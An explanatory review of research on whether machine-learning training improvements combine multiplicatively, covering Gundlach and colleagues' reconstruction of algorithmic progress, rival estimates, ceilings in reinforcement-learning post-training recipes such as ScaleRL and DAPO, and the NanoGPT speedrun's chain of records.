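In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Jack Sanderson and colleagues tested directly whether the savings multiply. They trained transformers with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps, adding layer normalization, RoPE and FlashAttention separately and then together. FlashAttention does the same calculation as standard attention but moves less data around the GPU's memory. They measured the gain as 50,000 divided by the number of steps a run needed to match the baseline's final loss.

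| Recipe | Gain, 50 million parameters | Loss (nats) | Gain, 110 million parameters | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.00 | 3.799 | 1.00 | 3.542 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 3.725 | 1.42 | 3.498 |
| RoPE | 1.87 | 3.725 | 1.35 | 3.398 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 3.794 | 1.00 | 3.532 |
| All three, predicted by multiplying | 3.65 | | 1.92 | |
| All three, measured | 3.48 | 3.656 | 1.80 | 3.287 |

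In the smaller model, the savings very nearly multiply. The measured gain is about 5 per cent below the prediction, which could easily be noise, since the measurement for FlashAttention was off by 6 per cent. FlashAttention leaves the calculation unchanged, so its true gain in steps is a factor of 1, but the measured gain was 1.06.

The results for the larger model are harder to interpret. The three changes overlap slightly when measured in steps, but together they reduced loss by 0.255 nats, more than the 0.198 nats their separate reductions add up to. The published gain for sparse attention, which lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones, is also inconsistent with its loss. That loss was 3.418 nats, well below the baseline's, so the gain must be at least 1 by the study's definition, but the published figure is 0.96.

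Sanderson and colleagues also collected gains from the papers that introduced various changes. These were 20 to 50 for the transformer, 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention, 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts layers, 1.7 for RoPE and 1.67 for layer normalization. Multiplying these figures gives a total gain of between 1,900 and 10,900. But in the experiments, the smaller model learned only about half as fast with sparse attention as the baseline did, a gain of 0.52. Counting steps understates the benefit of sparse attention, which is meant to save arithmetic within each step, mainly on long texts. Still, a product of published gains can be far too high if just one of them doesn't carry over to the new setting, even if the changes don't interact.

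### Four changes removed from a modern model

Gundlach and colleagues found a much larger gap between the predicted and measured savings. They compared a modern transformer with an old-style one that lacks four changes made since the original design of 2017:

- SwiGLU in place of GeLU, an activation function without gating.
- RMS normalization before each part of a layer, in place of layer normalization after it.
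- RoPE in place of sinusoidal encoding, which marks each token's position with a fixed pattern of waves.
- Cosine decay in place of a learning rate that falls with the inverse square root of the number of steps.

They measured the gain from each change separately on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trying at least three learning rates for each variant. They compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, the lowest loss that every variant reached. A model with that loss gives the correct token a typical probability of only 0.5 per cent. Normalizing before each part of a layer instead of after it cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, and replacing layer normalization with RMS normalization cut it by a factor of 1.09. The factor was 1.44 for RoPE and 1.17 for SwiGLU. The choice of schedule made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

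If the individual gains multiplied, the modern transformer would need 3.55 times less compute than the old-style one, but the measured saving was 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues then extended the comparison back to the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and was the leading type of language model before the transformer. For this comparison, the predicted saving was 21.7 times and the measured saving was 7.9 times.

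The measured gains come from curves fitted to many training runs. A footnote gives alternative figures from individual runs. The shares in the table are ratios of logarithms, so 100 per cent means that the combined saving equalled the product of the separate savings.

| Comparison | Predicted gain | Gain from fitted curves | Share of prediction | Gain from individual runs | Share of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
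| Old-style to modern transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 | 23% | 2.7 | 78% |
| LSTM to modern transformer | 21.7 | 7.9 | 67% | 5.9 | 58% |

For the four changes, less than a quarter of the predicted gain appeared when measured with fitted curves, but more than three-quarters appeared when measured with individual runs. Gundlach and colleagues prefer the fitted curves because they use them in the rest of the study. But the runs behind those curves used 40 tokens per parameter, while the tests of single changes used 20, so part of the gap may come from this difference.

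The LSTM comparison adds almost no independent evidence about interactions. Its prediction includes the same factor of 3.55, which leaves 6.1 for the step from the LSTM to the old-style transformer. The measured gains give 5.9 for that step (7.9 divided by 1.33), so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the same four changes. The share rises from 23 to 67 per cent only because the comparison includes a large step between two complete systems, whose gain multiplies with the next step's gain by construction.

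### What the shortfall means

Gundlach and colleagues call the improvements "sub-multiplicative", which sounds like overlap. Whether it is overlap depends on how they measured the single gains. According to their appendix, the starting point for those tests was identical to the modern transformer, so they swapped one modern part at a time for an old one. That is a leave-one-out ablation, and leave-one-out losses that add up to more than the joint gain are a sign that changes depend on one another. (The appendix also says that the starting point used GeLU. If so, they added SwiGLU instead of removing it, but SwiGLU is one of the smaller factors.)

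Their comparison with a Model T engine in a modern car fits this reading. Geiping and Goldstein's one-day BERT recipe showed the same kind of dependence: the losses from removing its changes separately added up to three times the gain from combining them. Neither result implies that a change helps less when the recipe already contains others.

A rough calculation shows how strong the dependence would have to be. Let a change's standalone gain be the gain from adding that one modern part to the old-style transformer. If the changes interact only in pairs, the product of the four standalone gains equals the square of the joint gain divided by the product of the leave-one-out gains. With the fitted joint gain, this is 1.33²/3.55, or about 0.5, so the four changes added one at a time would on balance have been harmful, and their separate effects would multiply to a doubling of the compute needed.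 With the joint gain from individual runs, the result is 2.7²/3.55, or about 2.1, which implies that the changes help alone and somewhat more together. This weaker dependence is easier to believe, since Narang and colleagues found that SwiGLU and RMS normalization each improved an older transformer. Four more sets of runs, each adding one modern part to the old-style transformer, would test this directly.

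Sanderson and colleagues added their changes to a baseline, so the small shortfall in their 50-million-parameter model, if it is real, indicates overlap. Sengupta's five changes overlapped more: their combined gain was about three-quarters of the sum of their standalone gains. The 23 per cent figure isn't comparable with these results because it comes from removing parts instead of adding them.

### Savings that grow with compute

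Even if changes don't interact with one another, multiplying their savings can give the wrong total when a saving depends on the amount of compute. To test for this, Gundlach and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and fitted the reducible loss of each type to a power of compute:

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the old-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Lowering the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 nats cuts the reducible part from 3.4 to 2.5. With these exponents, that cut takes about 98 times as much compute for an LSTM and about 27 times as much for a modern transformer, so the transformer's advantage is 3.6 times larger at the lower loss. The first version of the study reported the same pattern, with an advantage of 6.3 times at 5.3 nats and 26 times at 4.4.

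The two transformers have similar exponents, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the four newer changes as independent of scale. But if the small difference between the exponents is real, the joint saving grows by about 11 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute, and more than doubles between 10¹⁵ and 10²³ operations.

Another saving that grows with scale came from changing how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. This rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained. Kaplan and colleagues had based their advice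 on small experiments in which they left some parameters out of the count and used the same length of warm-up at every size.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much extra compute the older rule would require, assuming the Chinchilla formula for the loss is correct. They didn't train models to compare the two rules. By the formula, the rules are equally good at about 10¹⁹ operations, so a developer who tested both at that scale would have seen no reason to switch. Switching to the newer rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.4 at 10²² and 7.3 at 10²³.

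To reconstruct progress up to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied these savings at the scale of that year's large models. The product was 6,930 in the first version of the study and in the conference abstract, but it is 3,360 in the revised version. The four newer transformer changes contribute a factor of 1.33 to the revised figure, and mixture-of-experts layers contribute a factor of 2. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and the switch to Chinchilla scaling together contribute the remaining factor of about 1,260, which is 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

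A trend like the one Ho and colleagues fitted may therefore include gains that come from larger scale rather than new algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from 2026, gives a hypothetical example in which developers adopt the transformer in 2018, invent nothing afterwards and train larger models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times greater at the scale of 2025 than at that of 2018, the usual method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, although nobody had improved them.

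The choice of reference architecture matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with mixture-of-experts layers. The compute saving grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a factor of 2 relative to ordinary transformers.

Holding compute fixed removes the growth in savings that comes from scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) applies the first version's figures to 2017 to 2025. With compute rising as it did, the saving relative to an LSTM reached 21,400 times, doubling about every seven months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, it reached only 155 times and doubled about every 13 months. Almost all of that slower growth came from the arrival of the transformer. Contests to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible also miss any growth with scale, as Gundlach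 notes in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two formulas for capability. In the usual model, capability equals *A* times *T*, where *A* is algorithm quality and *T* is training compute, so doubling *A* always doubles capability. In the paper's extreme alternative, capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing unless *T* also rises. The paper says that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. Their experiments are good evidence against the usual model for the step from LSTMs to transformers, but much weaker evidence about the size of the effect in large models.

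### How firm the reconstruction is

The transformers in the scaling experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight GPUs. The largest used about 10¹⁸ operations, and the LSTMs used fewer than 10¹⁷. The estimates for large models extend the fitted curves to around 10²³ operations.

Small errors in the exponents have large effects over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 per cent in each direction, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations at its measured value. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860, which includes the 22,000 it is meant to explain. When they changed the exponent without holding that point fixed, the range was 17 to 2.16 million, but those curves no longer fit the measurements. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total in every case.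 Varying the assumed unpredictable part of the loss between 1.6 and 2.2 nats made much less difference.

Tuning is another source of error. Gundlach and colleagues found little published guidance on how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might raise the LSTM's exponent and shrink the gap. They had already lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 nats by turning off the dropout that earlier researchers had recommended. The tests also used passages of only 128 tokens. Transformers may have a larger advantage on longer texts, and the gain from RoPE probably depends on length too.

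The reconstruction also relies on multiplying separate savings, a method the joint tests give reason to doubt. Gundlach and colleagues reduced the factor for the four newer changes to allow for their interactions. But they took the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts layers from other papers, calculated the factor for Chinchilla scaling, and multiplied both by the rest. No experiment has measured those two changes together with the four newer ones.

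The factor of 2 may also be too low. Forethought points to two studies in which the gain from experts grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Replacing 2 with 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to about 11,800 and make experts the third change on the list whose gain depends on scale.

These measurements mostly leave out better training data. Loss depends on the text used to measure it, so it's a poor way to compare data sets, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by one of the researchers behind the 22,000-fold estimate, accepts that scale-dependent changes probably explain much of the trend. But it criticizes the extrapolation over five orders of magnitude and argues that better data explain a large part of the progress. In the year before the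 article was published, models improved without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent savings can't easily explain.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises a related puzzle. If a few changes to networks and scaling rules account for nearly all of the factor of 22,000, little is left for everything the reconstruction omits, such as the methods that made long texts practical. The essay estimates that, apart from the transformer itself and Chinchilla scaling, improvements to the learning algorithm have reduced compute by a factor of less than 10 since 2018. This estimate is the product of three rough guesses, which are 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested or took from other papers, and 2 for newer changes. The writer claims no expertise in the field, and no one has tested the assumption that the three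 factors multiply.

### Rival estimates

The 22,000 figure may be wrong. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that Ho and colleagues assume every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year. In reality, laboratories differ, and each chooses how much data and compute to use after seeing how well its methods work. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the formula attributes some of the methods' benefit to the data and understates progress. It overstates progress if better methods lead laboratories to use less data.

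Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45 per cent a year. The estimate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. To judge which case is closer to the truth, he compared the exponent relating loss to the amount of data, which is −0.37 in controlled experiments and about −0.04 in Ho and colleagues' formula. Estimating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so the estimate could be about nine times too high.

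A rate nine times lower means one-ninth as many halvings, not one-ninth the total, so the estimate of 22,000 would fall to about 3. That is less than the 7.9-fold advantage Gundlach and colleagues measured in tiny models, so the full correction can't apply to the whole estimate. Whitfill calls the correction a first pass, applies it only to the data side of the formula, and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

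Estimates for more recent years are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and estimates a saving of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. The first version of the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues implies only 2.2 times a year.

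These figures measure different things. The higher ones are based on models' test scores and include improvements made after pretraining, such as training a model to reason at length before it answers. They can also count distillation as a saving in compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the performance of BERT, the model it learned from, with 3 per cent of the training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT, even though DistilBERT could not have been trained this way without BERT.

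Records of published models are also too sparse to show whether savings grew with scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress by finding newer models that match older ones with less compute, but those older models don't cover a wide enough range of compute to test this. Settling the question would require repeating Gundlach and colleagues' joint and single-change tests at several much larger amounts of compute.

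## Changes that raise final performance and changes that only speed learning

A change can help a model reach the same score sooner, or reach a score that no amount of extra training would have produced without the change. A change that only speeds up learning affects the score less and less as training gets longer, so whether two such changes appear to add up depends on when the experimenter stops training.

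Scores often level off as training continues. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe this with a curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*₀ is the starting score, *C* is the compute used so far, and *A* is the ceiling, which the score approaches but never passes. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. Together, *C*mid and *B* determine how quickly the score approaches *A*.

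### Two changes that only raise the rate

Suppose a model starts at 0 points, has a ceiling of 60 and makes half its total gain in the first 4,000 GPU-hours, with *B* equal to 2. Changes X and Y each halve the compute needed to reach any given score without changing the ceiling, and together they cut that compute to a quarter.

| GPU-hours | Baseline | X or Y | X and Y | Sum of separate gains | Joint gain |
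|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 30.0 | 16.9 | 26.5 |
| 2,000 | 12.0 | 30.0 | 48.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| 4,000 | 30.0 | 48.0 | 56.5 | 36.0 | 26.5 |
| 16,000 | 56.5 | 59.1 | 59.8 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| 64,000 | 59.8 | 59.9 | 60.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

After 1,000 hours, X and Y together seem to gain more points than the sum of their separate gains. After 2,000 hours the combined gain equals that sum, and after 4,000 it is smaller. After 64,000 hours neither seems to have any effect. The saving in compute is the same throughout, so the changes in how their point gains combine come entirely from the shape of the learning curve.

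Suppose change Z raises the ceiling to 65 but doubles the compute needed to reach half the ceiling. After 4,000 hours, Z scores 13 while the baseline scores 30. Z overtakes the baseline at about 24,000 hours and scores 64 after 64,000. The baseline cannot reach 64, so Z has no finite compute-equivalent gain at that score.

### Reinforcement learning for language models

The best evidence on performance ceilings comes from reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a language model's reasoning after pretraining. The model writes several answers to each problem, usually in mathematics, and a program checks whether the final results are correct. Training then makes the tokens in answers that score above the problem's average more likely, and the tokens in answers that score below it less likely. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, none differs from the average, so the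 model learns nothing from the problem. Clipping keeps the updates small by removing a token's contribution to the gradient once its probability has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20 per cent. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a widely used version of this method.

### What moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing design choices, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They measured the pass rate, the share of correct answers, on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training. They first tested changes one at a time on a baseline similar to GRPO, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours.

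| Change | How it works | Effect on the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers in the last layer | Reduces mismatches between the software that writes answers and the software that trains on them | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| CISPO loss | Caps a token's weight instead of dropping the token | Ceiling rises by a large margin |
| Skipping uniform problems | Leaves out problems with all answers right or all wrong | Ceiling rises |
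| Retiring easy problems | Drops a problem for good once the pass rate on it reaches 90 per cent | Ceiling rises |
| PipelineRL | Lets writing and training run side by side, with less idle time | Learning speeds up, ceiling about the same |
| Batch-wide normalization | Divides rewards by their spread over the batch, not over one problem's answers | Little difference |

The combined recipe, ScaleRL, contains all six, along with a different way of averaging the loss and a phrase that cuts off overlong reasoning. Its ceiling is 0.61, the same as the baseline reached when 32-bit numbers were the only change.

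Khatri and colleagues then ran leave-one-out ablations of 16,000 GPU-hours each. The fitted ceilings all agreed to within 0.02, about as much as they varied among three repeats of the full recipe. The 32-bit numbers had raised the ceiling by 0.09 on the baseline, but removing them from ScaleRL made little difference. Going back to the loss from DAPO, an earlier recipe, left the ceiling about the same and lowered *B* from 2.01 to 1.77. Most of the parts seemed to affect only the speed of learning once the others were in place.

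One explanation is that the two changes address the same problem. The older loss drops tokens according to a ratio of two probabilities, one from each piece of software, so small mismatches can seriously disrupt training. More precise numbers reduce the mismatches, and CISPO may make them matter less. Either change may be enough on its own, but the ablations never removed both. The changes aren't always redundant, since 32-bit numbers did improve ScaleRL on a larger mixture-of-experts model.

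Alternatively, the early tests may have misjudged the ceilings. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and the fits exclude the first 1,500. That leaves fewer than 20 measurements for estimating both the ceiling and the rate, some taken shortly before the run became unstable. A change that only kept training stable could therefore look like one that raised the ceiling.

Some changes did raise the ceiling of the full recipe:

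| Version of ScaleRL | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Batches of 2,048 answers instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

The larger batch behaves like change Z. According to the fitted curves, the standard version achieves about 70 per cent of its total gain in the first 4,000 GPU-hours, while the version with larger batches achieves only about 15 per cent. A greedy search with runs of that length would reject the larger batch. The published fits include no run that combines larger batches with longer answers, so it is unknown whether their increases in the ceiling add up.

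### DAPO's stepwise table

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (*DAPO*, 2025) added five techniques to GRPO one after another. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, averaging scores over 32 attempts.

| Technique, in the order added | Score (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 | 6 |
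| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | 2 |
| Penalize answers that approach the limit | 41 | 3 |
| Weight every token equally | 42 | 1 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 | 8 |

The higher clipping limit lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise further. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28 per cent and kept the lower one at 20. GRPO gives each answer the same total weight, so each token in a long answer counts for less. Weighting every token equally removes this difference. Dynamic sampling discards problems whose sampled answers all get the same result and draws new problems until the batch is full.

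The table is good evidence that the whole package helped this model, since 20 points is a large gain. It is much weaker evidence about the individual changes, because it shows them added in only one order and reports no repeated training runs. Each score rests on 960 answers to the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, so sampling alone gives it a standard error of up to 1.6 points. The one-point gain from equal token weights could easily be chance.

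Dynamic sampling may have added 8 points partly because it was added last. Yu and colleagues found that the share of problems for which all of the model's answers were correct kept growing during training. Replacing those problems should therefore help more in a model that the earlier techniques have already improved.

A single score per recipe also can't show whether a technique raises the performance ceiling or only speeds learning. In a separate test, dynamic sampling reached the same score in fewer steps, which suggests that it speeds learning. But Khatri and colleagues consider its effect similar to that of a larger batch, which raised the ceiling in their experiments. Later advice also conflicts. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports no reliable benefit from dynamic sampling in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while *What Broke & Why* (2026),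 a practical guide, recommends it as the one DAPO technique to adopt for mathematics.

### Smaller recipes

Liu, Liu and colleagues argue in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) that many of these techniques are unnecessary. They tested common techniques in one codebase on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used both base models, which had only been pretrained, and aligned models, which had been trained further.

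Several techniques helped only in some settings. Weighting every token equally worked better on base models, but weighting every answer equally was usually better on aligned ones. A higher clipping limit helped aligned models but did little for base models or hurt them. Ignoring cut-off answers helped when answers were limited to 8,000 tokens but helped little at 20,000.

Lite PPO combines two techniques that had worked well on base models: weighting all tokens equally, and normalizing rewards by subtracting the average for the problem and dividing by the spread over the batch. It beat both GRPO and the full DAPO package on base models of both sizes.

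Lite PPO's success doesn't show that DAPO's techniques overlap. The comparison used base models, and the same study had found that a higher clipping limit was useless or harmful for them. DAPO may therefore have lost because some of its parts didn't suit the models. Each run also produced only about 512,000 answers (500 steps of 1,024), fewer than the roughly 768,000 that Khatri and colleagues leave out of their fits because they consider that early phase unrepresentative. Lite PPO may learn faster than DAPO, but its final performance could be higher or lower.

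*JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple recipe for much longer, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 4,380 steps using GRPO with a higher clipping limit and fixed settings. The model averaged 54.9 per cent on nine mathematics tests, compared with 53.1 for ProRL-V2, a more elaborate recipe that used about twice the compute.

They also tried adding techniques to the simple recipe. With DAPO's penalty for long answers, the score on the 2024 AIME levelled off at 50 per cent instead of 55, whereas the same penalty had added 3 points in Yu and colleagues' table. Bingxiang He and colleagues found that their model's answers became much less varied with the penalty, and they suspect that it settled on short answers before exploring enough. With both the penalty and a more lenient answer checker, the score levelled off at 45 per cent. They didn't test the checker without the penalty,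 so the further 5-point loss could come from the checker itself or from the combination.

Elaborate combinations can still raise final performance. *DCPO* (2025) reports that each of its three components individually improved on GRPO, and that the full set did better still and kept improving after the baselines had levelled off.

### How well anyone can measure a ceiling

A performance ceiling estimated by fitting a curve is a forecast that depends on the curve chosen. Khatri and colleagues fitted two curves to the first half of their 100,000-hour run. The power law predicted a final pass rate of 100 per cent and the saturating curve predicted 64.5 per cent. The rest of the run closely followed the saturating curve. This supports the saturating curve for long, stable runs, but most comparisons between recipes use far shorter ones.

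*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late, beyond most training budgets. In its experiments, a formula with no ceiling, in which the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, fitted about as well as the saturating curve. In mathematics, forecasts from either formula were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) had enough data to fit a ceiling only for its models with 20 million parameters. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports a more stable estimate, which fell by only 1.6 per cent when the researchers removed the last 30 per cent of a run. It still treats such fits as a supplement to long runs, not a substitute.

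Sorting changes into the two groups is therefore provisional. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists the data, the quality of the answer checker and the architecture among the factors that can change the ceiling, and the loss and numerical precision among those that mainly affect efficiency. This division agrees with Khatri and colleagues' leave-one-out ablations but not with their tests on the baseline, where precision and the loss had the clearest effects on the ceiling.

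Nobody appears to have repeated those ablations. The closest study, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), compares eight algorithms in about 240 runs on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Variants of the loss changed scores by only about one point, and the ranking of the algorithms reversed between model sizes and between tasks. Improvements that add up on one model may not add up on another, even if both are trained for equally long.

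### When to stop the comparison

The curves in the JustRL experiment separated only after about 2,000 steps, so anyone who stopped there would have concluded that the length penalty was harmless. Rainbow's distributional learning likewise showed no benefit for the first 40 million frames.

How long a test should run depends on how long the builder will train the final model. If training will end while scores are still climbing steeply, changes that speed up learning are worth having, and a higher plateau may never matter. Some large runs end this way. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), for example, describes a model whose score on a coding benchmark rose steadily from 58.4 to 72.6 as its developers did more reinforcement learning. If training will continue to the plateau, the same changes save compute but add almost nothing to the final score, and only changes that raise the plateau can still add up.

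Experimenters can also record the full learning curve for each recipe and compare the compute needed to reach several target scores. If two changes only speed up learning, their speedup factors should multiply at every target. If one recipe's compute advantage grows without limit as the target rises, its final performance is probably higher.

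## Long chains of small gains in training speed contests

A training speed contest sets a target score and measures how quickly anyone can train a model to reach it. The best-documented one, the NanoGPT speedrun, has produced nearly 100 records since May 2024. Each record started from the code of the one before, so the contest is an unusually long test of whether people can keep adding training improvements to earlier ones.

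### How the speedrun works

The public code repository modded-nanogpt hosts a contest to train a language model with 124 million active parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 nats in the least time. Contestants train on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, using a machine with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. They may change the architecture, the optimizer, the hyperparameters and the low-level code. The first entry took 45 minutes and used llm.c, a plain training program by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy.

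In April 2026 METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, analysed the 77 records set up to March of that year. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. If every record had cut the time by the same percentage, each cut would have been about 4.4 per cent.

The actual savings were very uneven. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the time of every record since January 2025 and puts the 20th at about three minutes. The early records therefore saved about 13 per cent each, and the next 57 about 1.3 per cent each.

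METR sorted the records by where each one's main idea came from, using an AI coding tool to read the code and discussion behind them.

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | Flash Attention 3, a faster way to compute attention | 6.7 |
| Adapted from existing work | Connections between distant layers, modelled on an image network | 3.0 |
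| Invented for the speedrun | The Muon optimizer | 1.6 |

Multiplying the three factors gives the total speedup, apart from rounding. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, when contestants were mostly catching up with published research. A third of the later records relied on inventions.

METR also rated how hard each idea was to think of. Changes rated shallow or moderate, such as adopting a library or tuning a setting, account for a factor of about 21 in the total speedup, and deeper ideas for only about 1.5. One shallow change was a switch to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for computing attention efficiently, which gave a 30 per cent speedup. The tool was sophisticated, but the contestant only had to adopt it.

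### What a chain of records proves

Each new record had to beat a recipe that already contained the surviving changes from earlier records. The speedrun therefore shows that dozens of improvements can work together, but not that improvements usually do, because the history leaves out changes that failed to speed up the current recipe.

Many ideas must have failed. In interviews for METR's second study of the contest, published in July 2026, two leading contestants said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. One tried about 30 ideas over three days. Only Paired Head Attention, a new form of attention, worked, and it cut the time by 3.1 per cent. Some of the failed ideas might have sped up the original 45-minute run but overlapped with changes already in the record.

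As in any stepwise table, the records' speedups multiply to the total whether or not the changes overlap.

The current recipe leaves out some changes that once set records. One record saved 0.7 per cent by adding partitioned hyper-connections, extra channels that carry information between layers. Four records later, a contestant replaced them with a single stored signal and saved another 0.8 per cent. A language model also has one table that turns tokens into vectors and another that turns vectors into predictions of tokens. One record came from making the two tables share parameters, which saved 2.5 per cent, and another soon afterwards came from separating them again for the last third of training.

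The number of records is also a poor measure of the number of improvements. Many records bundle several changes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), a contestant's account, lists Flash Attention 3, a change to how documents line up in a batch and a new schedule for the attention window as parts of the same submission. Other records came from software that the contestants didn't write. Upgrading PyTorch, the library that runs the training code, cut the time by 2.4 per cent in one record and 1.1 per cent in another. In 2025 a new timing rule and a newer version of PyTorch raised the standing record from 176.0 to 180.8 seconds, although the recipe was unchanged.

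Small measurement errors could build up along the chain. Run times vary between machines, so a contestant reruns the old record on the same hardware as the new recipe, and the official time falls by the difference. In one case described by METR, the official record was 86.10 seconds, the contestant's rerun of it took 86.74 and the new recipe took 86.22, so the official record fell by 0.52 seconds to 85.58. If contestants tended to submit lucky comparisons, the official time would drift further below the time anyone could reproduce. But after more than 70 records, the rerun in this example was only about 0.7 per cent slower than the official time. The total speedup is therefore reliable, even though some of the individual gains of a few tenths of a per cent may not be.

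### Why savings in time combine easily

The time a run takes is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. If one change cuts the number of steps by 2 per cent and another makes each step 2 per cent faster, their effects on the run time multiply exactly, provided neither change affects how much the other saves.

When changes speed up different parts of a training step, their combined speedup can exceed the product of their separate speedups. Suppose a step takes 100 milliseconds, of which attention takes 50, the feed-forward networks 30 and communication between GPUs 20. Halving the communication time saves 10 per cent. If an earlier record has already halved the feed-forward time, the step takes only 85 milliseconds, and the same change saves nearly 12 per cent. Savings in the same part tend to overlap. In one record, contestants removed the first feed-forward network, which eliminated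 the benefit of any earlier work on making that network faster.

This calculation probably explains only a small part of the speedrun's success. Gundlach used AI tools to help estimate the number of arithmetic operations behind each record, and found that it fell almost as fast as the record time. Performing the operations faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1. Most of the speedup came from changes that reduced the number of operations needed to reach the target loss, and these changes have no such built-in reason to combine well.

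### A late jump

Brunborg reported the latest record, 6.7 seconds, on October 28, 2026. That is about 400 times as fast as the original run. The previous record was 39.9 seconds. One new method therefore brought a nearly sixfold speedup, which is larger than the combined speedup from all the other records since January 2025.

| Main changes in the record | Time before (s) | Time after (s) | Reduction (%) |
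|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers in the output layer, new final learning rate | 204.0 | 188.5 | 7.6 |
| Paired Head Attention | 112.7 | 109.2 | 3.1 |
| Bigram Hash Embedding | 104.9 | 99.3 | 5.3 |
| Smaller attention vectors, more 8-bit arithmetic | 73.8 | 67.8 | 8.1 |
| Large table of token sequences, new optimizer, fewer layers and other changes | 67.6 | 39.9 | 40.9 |
| N-gram hints | 39.9 | 6.7 | 83.2 |

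Until October, the machine's ordinary processors were mostly idle during a run. Brunborg used them to build a lookup table of short token sequences, called n-grams, and the tokens that follow each one in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The benefit is clearest on passages that appear only one to five times in that text. On such passages, including a speech from *The Merchant of Venice*, losses were 3.4 to 4.6 nats for a model without hints and 0.03 to 0.19 for the model with them. Most of the total gain, however, comes from everyday phrases.

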